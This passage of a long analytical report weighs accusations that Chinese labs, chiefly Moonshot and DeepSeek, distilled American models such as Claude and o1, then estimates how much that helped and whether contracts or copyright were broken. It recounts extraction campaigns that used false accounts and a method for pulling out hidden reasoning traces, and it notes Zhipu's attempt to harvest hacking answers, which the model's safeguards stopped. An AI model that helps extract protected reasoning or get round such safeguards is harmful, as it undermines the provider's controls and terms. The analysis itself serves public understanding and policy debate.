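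The cost missing from DeepSeek's figures would also have been small. R1's fine-tuning set contained an estimated 6.4 billion tokens. Buying all of them from o1, at OpenAI's price at the time of 60 dollars per million output tokens, would have cost about 384,000 dollars, or 7 percent of the V3 figure. At GPT-4o's price of 10 dollars, they would have cost 64,000 dollars. The higher sum would more than double the reported cost of R1's own training, but DeepSeek would still appear to have trained a strong model cheaply. The objection is stronger if it is about what DeepSeek saved by not paying human experts.

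### How the claims about R1 stand

The weakest claim is that DeepSeek built R1 by copying o1's reasoning. OpenAI hid that reasoning, DeepSeek has described a different method in detail, and other labs have made it work. R1's base model did learn from some text written by OpenAI's models, as DeepSeek has acknowledged, but the same is probably true of every large model trained on web pages from 2024.

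DeepSeek plausibly also used GPT answers deliberately when it fine-tuned V3 or its predecessors, and Gemini's reasoning for the May 2025 update. The writing tests support both claims but do not rule out innocent explanations. Microsoft's and OpenAI's claims about people linked to DeepSeek rest entirely on records that neither company has published. Anthropic's counts for DeepSeek date from 2026, so they are not evidence about R1.

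### The White House claim about Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The blogger scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that its 2.8 trillion parameters made it by far the largest open-weight model at the time. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The blogger objected that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work and that none tested serious mathematics. According to CyberScoop, Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

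Six days after the announcement, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. He also accused it of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios gave no evidence that K3 was trained on Fable 5's answers, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible. If Moonshot did obtain the chips, they would explain part of K3's strength without any copying.

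| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 May | Anthropic releases Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 1 July | OpenAI's earliest sign of the campaign it later links to Moonshot |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces K3 |
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 |
| 24–25 July | OpenAI sees 16,000 suspicious prompts |
| 28 July | OpenAI says it has fully disrupted the campaign |
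| 10 September | Anthropic reports on Moonshot's use of Claude |
| 30 September | OpenAI accuses Moonshot |

Moonshot had 37 days between Fable's release and K3's announcement. At the average rate Anthropic reports for Moonshot, about 250,000 exchanges a day, it could have collected a million single answers in four days. At 50 exchanges per coding-agent task, it could have collected about 185,000 tasks in 37 days, still a useful fine-tuning set. Moonshot would also have had to filter the answers and train on them in those 37 days.

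So Fable's answers could have improved K3 late in its training, but they could not have been its basis, because Moonshot must have pre-trained a model that large mostly or entirely before 9 June.

Anthropic's account fits poorly with Kratsios's. Its September report says that the campaigns it had attributed to Chinese labs targeted its "Opus-class models", and that only one distillation case involved Fable. In that case, according to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on hacking but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Anthropic also counted customer requests that Moonshot relayed to Claude, and the vast majority went to Opus. The report does not say that Moonshot used Fable, although it covers May to July and came out seven weeks after Kratsios made the accusation.

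Anthropic's failure to mention Fable counts against the claim, because Anthropic can see Fable's traffic and had a strong motive to report that a rival was copying its best model. The claim could still be true. Anthropic selected its cases and may have missed some traffic, Moonshot may have bought transcripts of other customers' exchanges with Fable, and the White House may have intelligence of its own.

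### OpenAI's accusation

On 30 September OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July and grew until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

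OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot, and told CyberScoop that it was withholding more information "for security reasons". It also said it did not know whether all the activity was related, so the 15,000 users may not all have worked for one lab. Sixteen thousand prompts over two days is about 3 percent of the daily rate that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot. That many prompts would be enough to test a method or teach a narrow skill.

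The timing of the traffic matters more than its volume, because the peak came eight days after Moonshot announced K3. Only the small amount of traffic from the first half of July could have contributed to the model as announced. The rest could have gone only into an updated K3 or a successor. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation to improve its own models. OpenAI wrote more cautiously that the activity was "consistent with adversarial distillation". That claim concerns the collection of reasoning and does not show that Moonshot trained K3 on it.

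Anthropic alleges that Moonshot used a similar method on Claude, which makes OpenAI's attribution more believable. But the method alone does not identify Moonshot, because Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of using it, and a researcher had warned providers in May of the weakness it exploits.

### An independent test of K3

The best public evidence about K3's training comes from an academic comparison with Opus 4.8 in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had obtained some of Opus's hidden reasoning through a flaw that providers have since closed. They tested K3 on 30 difficult exam questions, half of them in science and mathematics. In one condition, K3 reasoned and answered unaided. In the other, the researchers began K3's reasoning with the first 1 percent of Opus's reasoning on the same question, sometimes only four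 or five tokens, and K3 wrote the rest.

They then measured how many short token sequences K3's visible answer shared with the opening of Opus's answer. For each question, they drew batches of up to 100 attempts and scored the closest match in each batch, which raises the scores in both conditions. They ran the same test on Inkling, another open-weight model.

| Model | Questions | Overlap with Opus's answer, unaided | Overlap after Opus's opening words |
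|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3 | Other subjects | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | Other subjects | 0.239 | 0.241 |

K3's answers moved towards Opus's on 29 of the 30 questions, while Inkling's hardly moved. In one geometry problem, the four tokens "This is a known" raised K3's best overlap from 0.18 to 0.80. To check whether K3 simply imitates any text it is given, the researchers also started its reasoning with Inkling's words, but this produced no significant shift towards Inkling's answers.

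A few words therefore seem to switch K3 into a writing style it shares with Opus. Training on Opus's reasoning would explain this well, and so would a large amount of Claude's text in data that Moonshot bought or downloaded. Moonshot could not have relayed the questions to Claude, because Panfilov and colleagues ran K3 through Fireworks, an American company that hosts open-weight models.

Two further measurements support the same conclusion. Opening words from Opus also shifted the reasoning style of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 towards Opus, and opening words from GPT-5.6 Sol shifted K3 towards Sol. Inkling and DeepSeek's V3.1 showed no comparable change. K3 and GLM-5.2 were also much better than Inkling and DeepSeek's V4-Flash at predicting text by Opus and Sol. The prediction result is weaker evidence, because a very large model tends to predict any text better than a small one, and Rawat and colleagues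 found that such raw scores often identify the wrong teacher.

Panfilov and colleagues call their findings "suggestive but inconclusive", and the small number of comparison models supports that caution. If a test correctly clears two models that had not copied Opus, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 78 percent. The researchers also tried the test only with Opus, not with Fable. They found that Fable's hidden reasoning was better protected, because weaker Claude models rejected it.

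The test nevertheless weakens one argument in Moonshot's favour, that the 37 days between Fable's release and K3's announcement were too few to train K3 on Fable's answers. Opus 4.8 had been out for only 49 days when Moonshot announced K3. If K3 did learn from Opus 4.8, Moonshot can turn a new model's answers into training data within 49 days, and 37 days looks less like an obstacle. However, K3 could have picked up the style from earlier Opus models, which had been available for longer.

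### How the claims about K3 stand

Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment on K3 before publication, and the outlet's report on OpenAI's accusation includes no reply from the company either. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the September advisory by saying that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry's response did not address K3 or the traffic.

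K3 likely learned from Opus's text, either directly or through data that others had collected. Anthropic's logs and the academics' test are independent of each other, and both point to Opus. It is plausible that Moonshot collected the text itself, against Anthropic's terms, but that claim depends on account records that Anthropic has not published. OpenAI's attribution also rests on unpublished records, and most of the activity it describes happened too late to have been used in training K3. No published evidence supports the White House's claim about Fable.

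Anthropic could test that claim without revealing anything about its customers, because it has Fable's full reasoning and K3's weights are public. If K3 predicted Fable's reasoning much better than an earlier Kimi model did, and improved more on Fable's reasoning than on Opus's, that would support Kratsios's accusation.

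## Estimating how much the copying helped

Kimi K3 probably learned from Claude Opus's text, but that does not establish how much worse K3 would have been without it. Uplift is the difference between the model a lab released and the model it would have released without the distilled data. Nobody can test the second model, so every estimate of uplift depends on an assumption about what the lab would have done instead.

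A lab that lost access to Claude could pay people to write solutions, fine-tune its model on the model's own successful attempts, or switch to an open-weight teacher. Suppose a lab's model scores 70 on a test after training on Claude's answers, and would have scored 66 with an open-weight teacher's answers and 50 with no worked examples. Training on worked examples then added 20 points, but using Claude's answers instead of the open-weight teacher's added only 4. The accusations concern Claude and other closed American models, so the 4-point difference is the relevant one, but most published experiments measure something closer to the 20 points.

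### Experiments that measure the gain

The simplest experiment is to test a model, fine-tune it on a teacher's answers and test it again. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley did this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published in May 2023. At the time, many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announcing that the results rivalled ChatGPT. The students in the paper had between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters and trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

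On tests with checkable answers, however, the students had closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that their training data covered heavily. Training on more ChatGPT text did not help, but starting from a larger base model did. The students had picked up ChatGPT's tone and layout, which impressed the raters, without gaining much of its knowledge. This is the best experimental support for the idea that distillation copies a model's style but not its abilities. But ChatGPT's answers in 2023 came without long reasoning traces, and later experiments that used traces found much larger gains.

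In January 2025 two teams published results for the same student model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Sky-T1 came from Berkeley and s1 from a group led by researchers at Stanford. Both teams tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 specialist science questions.

| Project | Teacher | Examples | AIME before | AIME after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
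|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 16.7% | 43.3% | 45.5% | 56.8% |
| s1 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 49.0% | 56.6% |

The untrained student got 5 AIME questions right in one team's test and 8 in the other's. Test settings and chance can therefore move an AIME score by 10 percentage points, a large part of a gain of 23 or 27.

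The s1 team collected 59,000 examples and picked 1,000 of them for difficulty and variety. Training on all 59,000 gave one more correct AIME answer than training on the chosen 1,000, while training on a random 1,000 gave four fewer. A thousand examples can contain very little mathematics, so the student model must already have had most of the ability it needed, and the examples mainly trained it to work at length before answering. The number of exchanges a lab collects is therefore a poor guide to how much it gains, since collecting fifty times as many may add almost nothing.

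DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 includes a comparison closer to the choice a lab faces. DeepSeek trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, and fine-tuned another on 800,000 examples written mostly by R1. The first copy scored 47.0 percent on AIME and 55.0 on GPQA, and the distilled copy scored 72.6 and 62.1. Distillation therefore scored about 26 points higher in mathematics and 7 points higher in science than reinforcement learning alone.

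Javaheri and colleagues' 2026 experiments, described earlier, had the opposite result, with reinforcement learning beating distillation in almost every case. One likely reason for the difference is that R1 was far stronger than a 32-billion-parameter model could become through reinforcement learning alone. The uplift seems to depend on how far ahead the teacher is and how much reinforcement learning the lab can run, so a lab with weak infrastructure gains most.

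The choice of teacher matters too, and the strongest model is not always the best teacher. In June 2025 the OpenThoughts project found that student models trained on outputs from Alibaba's QwQ-32B did better than those trained on outputs from R1, although R1 itself scored higher on several of the tests. Both teachers are open-weight models. If similar results hold for the leading labs, distilling from Claude could help only slightly more than distilling from the next best teacher, even where distillation in general helps a lot.

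None of these experiments closely resembles the accused labs' situation. The student models had at most 32 billion parameters, against K3's 2.8 trillion. They also started with little or no reasoning ability, so the teacher's traces gave them a new skill, whereas the accused labs had good reasoning models of their own by 2026. The tests were mostly mathematics and science questions, but Anthropic says the labs mainly wanted Claude's ability to write software, use tools and carry out long tasks.

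### Anthropic's unpublished result

In September, Anthropic wrote that its own research had found "significant uplift" from distillation in agentic tasks, coding, data analysis and logical reasoning, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected.

Anthropic did not name the student model or give the number of exchanges, the tests used, or the scores before and after distillation. The phrase "fewer exchanges" is vague, because the campaigns ranged from 400,000 exchanges for Xiaomi to 151 million for Alibaba. If Anthropic's experiment used a million exchanges, it would be relevant to Alibaba and Moonshot but not to Xiaomi. Anthropic also did not say whether it had trained the student further with reinforcement learning, as a lab would. Such training could produce some of the same gains and so shrink the difference that distillation makes.

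Its claim is still easy to believe, because the s1 experiment had already produced a large gain from 1,000 examples. But if so few examples can produce a large gain, we can't tell from "significant uplift" how much the other exchanges added.

Anthropic also makes the broader claim that a student captures the teacher's general reasoning and so improves on tasks the distiller never targeted. Gudibande and colleagues found the opposite in 2023, but their students had no reasoning traces to learn from. The science scores in the table above give this claim some support, since they rose by 8 to 11 points in students trained largely on mathematics and code.

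Anthropic could settle much of this with one published experiment. It could fine-tune one copy of an open-weight model on a million Claude exchanges and a second copy on a million answers from the best open-weight teacher, then give both the same reinforcement learning. The difference between their scores would be Claude's own contribution, which was 4 points in the earlier example. Publishing the experiment would not expose the company's detection methods, although it might show distillers which of Claude's answers were worth collecting.

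In February Anthropic had already made a stronger claim than such an experiment could support. It wrote that the Chinese labs' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and used this to argue that export controls on chips were working better than they seemed to be. It offered counts of exchanges as evidence, but no measurements of the models.

### What outside experts estimate

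The most careful public attempt to quantify how much copying helped is Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs*. It starts from the fact that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It then examines whether labs with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference by inventing better algorithms, reimplementing American ideas or training on American models' outputs.

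The first two help both sides, because American labs also hire good researchers and read Chinese papers. Training on a stronger model's outputs favours the lab that is behind, so the essay treats it as the best explanation of how smaller labs keep up. The essay guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it.

The evidence behind that guess is patchy, as the essay admits. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the students reached their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute than undistilled models would need, and their scores on MATH, a mathematics test, with at least hundreds of times less. The large gap between these results suggests that neither test measures general ability well. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of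 its recipe, so a factor of six is an upper limit. OpenAI's "mini" models seem, judging from their speed, to have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 percent of the time. These figures measure savings in compute, data and parameters respectively, so they can't simply be averaged.

The R1 experiments also show how far a student can trail a much larger teacher. The table gives the number of percentage points by which each student trailed R1, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

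| Student's parameters | Behind R1 on AIME | Behind on MATH | Behind on GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 7.2 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| 14 billion | 10.1 | 3.4 | 12.4 |
| 7 billion | 24.3 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 50.9 | 13.4 | 37.7 |

The Frontier Model Forum describes distillation as transferring capabilities "with minimal performance loss". That is fair for the largest student model on MATH but badly wrong for the smallest on AIME, and on most tests whether it holds depends on the student's size. The accused labs' flagship models are huge, though, so size limits their gains from distillation much less than it limits those of a model meant for a phone.

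Lambert bases his view on experience with training open models, not on a calculation. He wrote in Interconnects, in response to the February accusations, that the benefits of distillation are very uneven. He thought a lab without a training pipeline for some skill could get a massive boost from a frontier model's data, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. The amounts he estimated for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he did not think distillation was crucial to the Chinese labs' post-training abilities.

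In his later post, Lambert judged that Fable 5 came too late to affect either K3 or GLM-5.2, Zhipu's model from the same period. He also argued that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows. That argument is strongest where a student model imitates answers. It is weaker for the other uses of Claude that Anthropic alleges, in which Claude supplies tasks, tests and graders for reinforcement learning, because more reinforcement learning could then increase Claude's contribution.

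Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, expects that losing access would be "a temporary setback for some labs". He sees no technical obstacle to building the data industry that China lacks, and thinks demand should create it because the business has low margins and is easy to enter. He doesn't estimate how long that would take, but he also reports that existing Chinese vendors are of poor quality, which suggests that it would not be quick.

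Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House select committee on China that the campaigns were serious, but that distillation can improve models only "to a limited extent" and does not fully explain Chinese progress (Chan 2026). As evidence, he cited original Chinese research that American researchers recognise, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's methods for reducing the compute and memory that long texts require. This evidence rules out only the claim that copying explains everything, because a lab can be inventive and still depend on Claude for data. Chan says Chinese labs are close to American ones because of a mix of efficient models, smuggled chips, rented computing abroad and distillation, but he does not estimate how much each contributed.

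The labs' behaviour is also evidence that the copying helped, because they would not have run thousands of false accounts, at some legal risk, for data that made no difference. But the answers were so cheap that even a modest gain would have justified the effort and risk.

### The US government's two views

The independent estimates fall between two positions that the US government took in 2026. In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the Chinese firms' strategy. The White House was more dismissive of the results in an April memorandum, which claimed that distilled models do not match the original's full performance but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost (quoted in Lebovic 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*).

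Both statements could be true, because a firm can build its strategy around a method that helps less than it hopes. The agencies' statement is about how much the firms rely on distillation, while the memorandum's is about how good the result is. Neither gives any model's score with and without the distilled data.

Noah Lebovic, whose team finds and tests software vulnerabilities, checked the memorandum's claim with ten hacking scenarios that no developer could have trained for, because they were based on flaws his team had found and not published. One of the flaws allowed an attacker to take over accounts at a major American bank. Each model had a budget of 5 million tokens and, in a second run, 25 million. Zhipu's GLM 5.1, which others allege was distilled from Opus 4.6, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both did better than Opus 4.6. A small Qwen 3.6 model, which can run on a laptop when compressed,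 beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios.

Lebovic thinks the memorandum was right until a few months before he wrote. Qwen 3.5, the large model in the previous generation, scored well on public benchmarks but badly on his private scenarios, which is the pattern the White House described. He also notes that the newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still beat GLM 5.1.

Ten scenarios from one field are a small sample, and a model that refuses part of a hacking task would lose points for caution. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model is a hollow copy. It also suggests that copying doesn't fully explain the model's ability, because a student that beats its alleged teacher on unpublished problems has probably gained something from its own training or from other teachers. Lambert mentions a similar case inside Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of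 the larger Opus, and credits much of this to good distillation from Opus.

Lebovic published on 24 April 2026, so the exchanges that Anthropic counted for Alibaba from May to July and for Zhipu in June and July cannot have improved the models he tested. Earlier, smaller or undetected campaigns may have improved them.

### What the capability gap shows

People often use the small gap between Chinese and American models as a measure of copying. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index and records when each country's models first reach a given level. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

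In the index's scores for December 2025, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 145.3. No Chinese model had yet matched the 146.8 that OpenAI's o3 scored in April. By December, the leading American models were at 152.0 (GPT-5.2) and 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro). These scores predate every campaign for which Anthropic has given dates.

The gap in months is also imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025 with a score of 145.1, putting it nearly seven months behind o3, but the index gives a range of 142.8 to 147.0 for its score. At the top of that range, the first American model to score as high was xAI's Grok 4, and the gap would be about four months. At the bottom, the gap would be more than seven months.

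Even an exact gap would not reveal the uplift. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's capability depends only on effective compute, meaning the compute a lab uses multiplied by how efficiently it uses it. If American labs' effective compute grows by a factor G each year, a rival with 1/C of the compute and an efficiency advantage of m is behind by

$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln(C/m)}{\ln G}$$

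because the American labs had the rival's present effective compute that long ago. With C at 10, the seven-month average implies a different advantage for each assumed rate of growth.

| Assumed yearly growth in American effective compute | Lag if the rival had no advantage | Advantage implied by a lag of seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 17.2 months | 3.9 times |
| 10 times | 12.0 months | 2.6 times |
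| 30 times | 8.1 months | 1.4 times |

A seven-month lag can therefore mean that Chinese labs get almost four times as much out of their compute as American ones, or only 40 percent more. And m includes everything that makes the rival's compute more productive, such as better algorithms, ideas taken from American papers and, in part, tuning for the tests. If American effective compute grew tenfold a year and distillation alone tripled the rival's efficiency, the predicted lag would be 6.3 months. The predicted lag would be the same if better algorithms tripled efficiency without any distillation.

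A distiller also can't copy a model before its release, so one would expect a steady lag of some months from heavy copying, as one would from independent labs with less compute. Epoch AI's April essay attributes the stable gap mainly to a stable difference in compute, and quotes Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, as saying the gap may be widening. Lambert adds that Chinese labs approach benchmarks in a way that makes the gap look smaller than it is.

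### The delays reported in November 2026

A natural experiment is an event that changes one cause and leaves the others alone, so outsiders can see its effect. American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation during 2026. If the accused labs then slowed down, that would help show how much the copied data had been worth. Reuters reported such a slowdown on 26 November, but the US rule on overseas computing had taken effect a week earlier and may also have contributed.

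Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, two people told Reuters. One of them said safeguards against distillation were partly to blame, according to The Business Times. Z.AI then aimed to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the computing rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said that the safeguards had slowed its work. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, the gap between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027.

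| Reported effect | Has it happened? | Could safeguards explain it? | Could the computing rule explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 missed November | Yes | Partly, on one person's word | Hardly, since the rule took effect on 19 November |
| GLM-5.5 slips into 2027 | No, a forecast | It could add to the delay | Yes, on the same person's word |
| Moonshot's work slowed | Yes, on one person's word | Yes | Not mentioned as a cause |
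| Kimi K4 slips to mid-2027 | No, a forecast | Not mentioned as a cause | Yes, if Moonshot loses all overseas access |

Only the first delay is a missed date. A model due in November must have been close to finished when the rule took effect, so the rule can explain little of the delay unless data centres had begun turning Chinese customers away in advance. The other possible causes are the safeguards and several ordinary problems. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released on 23 November, and training runs that large often overrun. Z.AI has also started to use its own data centre with Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's, and moving to new chips can slow a lab down.

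If the safeguards caused the whole slip from November to the end of December, they delayed Z.AI by one or two months, compared with an average gap of seven. They probably caused only some of that delay, because Reuters' source blamed them only in part. Even the full slip would not measure the total uplift from distillation, because Z.AI still had the answers it had collected before the safeguards tightened and could still use other teachers. It would measure only what Z.AI lost when some teachers became harder to copy, which corresponds to the 4 points in the example at the start, not the 20.

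Moonshot's case is weaker evidence of a delay. It announced K3 on 16 July, so at its usual pace K4 would arrive around mid-January 2027 and was not yet late when Reuters published. Moonshot's reported switch to Google and Meta is more informative. The company evidently still thinks answers from American models are worth collecting, and a source called the substitutes attractive. If their answers are nearly as good as Claude's, blocking Claude alone does little to hinder Moonshot.

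The two labs are not equally exposed to the rule, which may help to separate the causes later. Moonshot rents computing abroad to train its models and has been looking for more capacity in Europe. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for K3. If so, they would account for part of that model's strength without any copying. Z.AI's own data centre makes it less dependent on foreign chips.

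If Moonshot releases K4 in January despite the safeguards, losing easy access to Claude and GPT as teacher models cannot have delayed it much. If K4 is late and Moonshot has kept its overseas computing, the safeguards become the more likely cause. If Moonshot has lost that computing, a delay would be almost no evidence about the effect of distillation. A late GLM-5.5 would be stronger evidence that the safeguards caused a delay than a late K4 would, provided that Z.AI's Chinese chips work as planned. Both labs also have a reason to blame American measures for delays they caused themselves, so the quality of the models, once anyone can download them, will be better evidence than the labs' explanations for their release dates.

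## Deciding whether a law or contract was broken

How much another model's answers improved a lab's own model affects the money a court might award more than whether the lab is liable. A lab can break the law while collecting answers that turn out to be useless, and a large improvement doesn't make lawful collection illegal.

As far as news reports show, no AI developer had sued another over distillation by early December 2026. Anthropic had filed no such suit, although Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime, told the Global Times in June that it was using litigation to protect a monopoly (Chen and Zhang). Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, noted that model creators had suspended accounts but never sued for money or an injunction to enforce their terms. Any view of the law is therefore a prediction from older cases about scraping,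 databases and legal research.

Getting a model's answers and training on them are separate acts, and a lab is more likely to be liable for how it got the answers. *License to Distill*, by the venture capital firm Variant, analyzes each legal claim using this distinction. Variant wants distillation to stay legal as a check on the largest labs, yet it concedes that American companies have strong claims over false accounts. Those claims are also easier to prove, because a provider's logs record access but not training. In a civil suit, the provider only has to show that its version of the facts is more likely true than not.

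### Breach of contract

Under Anthropic's terms, California law applies to contracts with customers outside Europe. That law requires a provider to prove that a contract existed, that it kept its side, that the customer broke the contract and that the breach caused the provider a loss. The contract is usually easy to prove, because customers click to accept the terms when they open an account, and American courts routinely enforce such agreements.

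Anthropic's training terms bar customers from using Claude to train competing models and from reverse engineering it. Its access terms require accurate account details and forbid sharing credentials, reselling the service without approval and bypassing protective measures.

LinkedIn won a claim under terms of the second kind against hiQ Labs, which had copied profiles from LinkedIn's site and hired contractors who used fake profiles. In November 2022 a federal judge in California found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the next month hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it.

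A lab's best defence to a claim under the training terms is preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. The federal Copyright Act displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright, even over writing that copyright does not protect. Contract law is state law, so a lab would argue that the Act displaces a ban on training with Claude's answers because the ban gives Anthropic a private copyright in them.

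Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract that restricts copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and put the listings online for profit, although the licence allowed only personal use. Copyright did not protect the listings, but the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract restricts only the people who agree to it, while copyright restricts everyone. Most courts have followed that reasoning, but in 2022 the federal appeals court in New York did not. It ruled against the lyrics website Genius, which had sued Google for copying its transcriptions, because it found that Genius's terms only duplicated copyright.

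In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a less favorable case for AI companies, a federal judge in California held that X could not use its standard terms to stop a company from copying public posts that X did not own, because this would let X "entrench its own private copyright system". Anthropic likewise gives its users whatever rights exist in Claude's answers and then restricts how they may use those answers. But X's posts were on a public website, while Claude writes each answer for a customer who pays for it and makes a promise in return. The judge also said that negotiated contracts between businesses did not raise the same concern. The parties settled in June 2025, before any appeal, so the ruling does not bind other courts. A training ban in a paid API contract seems somewhat more likely than not to survive a preemption challenge.

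Anthropic has weakened its position on this point. When Reddit sued it for scraping posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, Anthropic argued that federal copyright law displaced Reddit's claims. A federal judge disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court, where Anthropic has made the argument again, according to Variant. Anthropic is formally free to argue the opposite against a distiller, but the distiller's lawyers would quote its filings from the Reddit case.

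Preemption is less likely to defeat the access terms, because lying about one's identity is not copying. The provider still has to show that the access caused a loss. The judge in *Bright Data* accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data but dismissed the contract claim, partly because the only properly pleaded loss came from copying and selling the posts. A distiller that paid for the model's answers could make the same objection, so it would help a provider to have records of what it spent on investigating false accounts and refunding their victims.

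A distiller could also argue that a contract's ban on competing breaks antitrust law. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), the plaintiffs claimed that LinkedIn had offered access to its API only to companies that promised not to compete, and a judge let the claim proceed. No court has decided whether such conditions are unlawful. A distiller would have to show harm to competition in the whole market, not only to itself, which would be hard against one of several rival labs.

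A contract binds only the parties who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley point out that users can post answers online and competitors can then train on them without accepting the terms. The same applies when a lab buys transcripts from a reseller. The provider can sue the reseller, but it can hold the lab liable only by showing that the two acted together, or that the lab knew of the contract and deliberately caused the reseller to break it (tortious interference).

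### Copyright

A copyright plaintiff must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original expression. Distillers copy a model's answers, but American copyright protects only human authorship. The federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Some scholars argue that the people who design and train a model can count as authors of its output. Even if a court agreed, Anthropic's terms assign its rights in the output to the user.

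A provider could claim instead that the answers are derived from the model's weights, as a film is derived from a novel. But the weights are numbers set by a training process, and copyright does not cover processes or methods of operation. Copyright in the selection of the training data would not help either, since the answers do not reveal what the provider selected. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, but the locks here probably do not protect a copyrighted work. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*, an Australian analysis, also expresses doubt that learning from a model's answers infringes copyright.

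If a court found a valid copyright, the distiller would argue fair use. American courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Two California rulings in June 2025 favoured AI developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge held that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a library was not. Anthropic later settled with the authors for 1.5 billion dollars, or about 3,000 dollars per book, according to Fortune (2026). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

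*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is closer to distillation. Thomson Reuters owns the legal research service Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Westlaw refused to license its material to Ross, a startup building a legal search engine, because Ross was a competitor, according to the ABA Journal. Ross then hired the company LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. They based many of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

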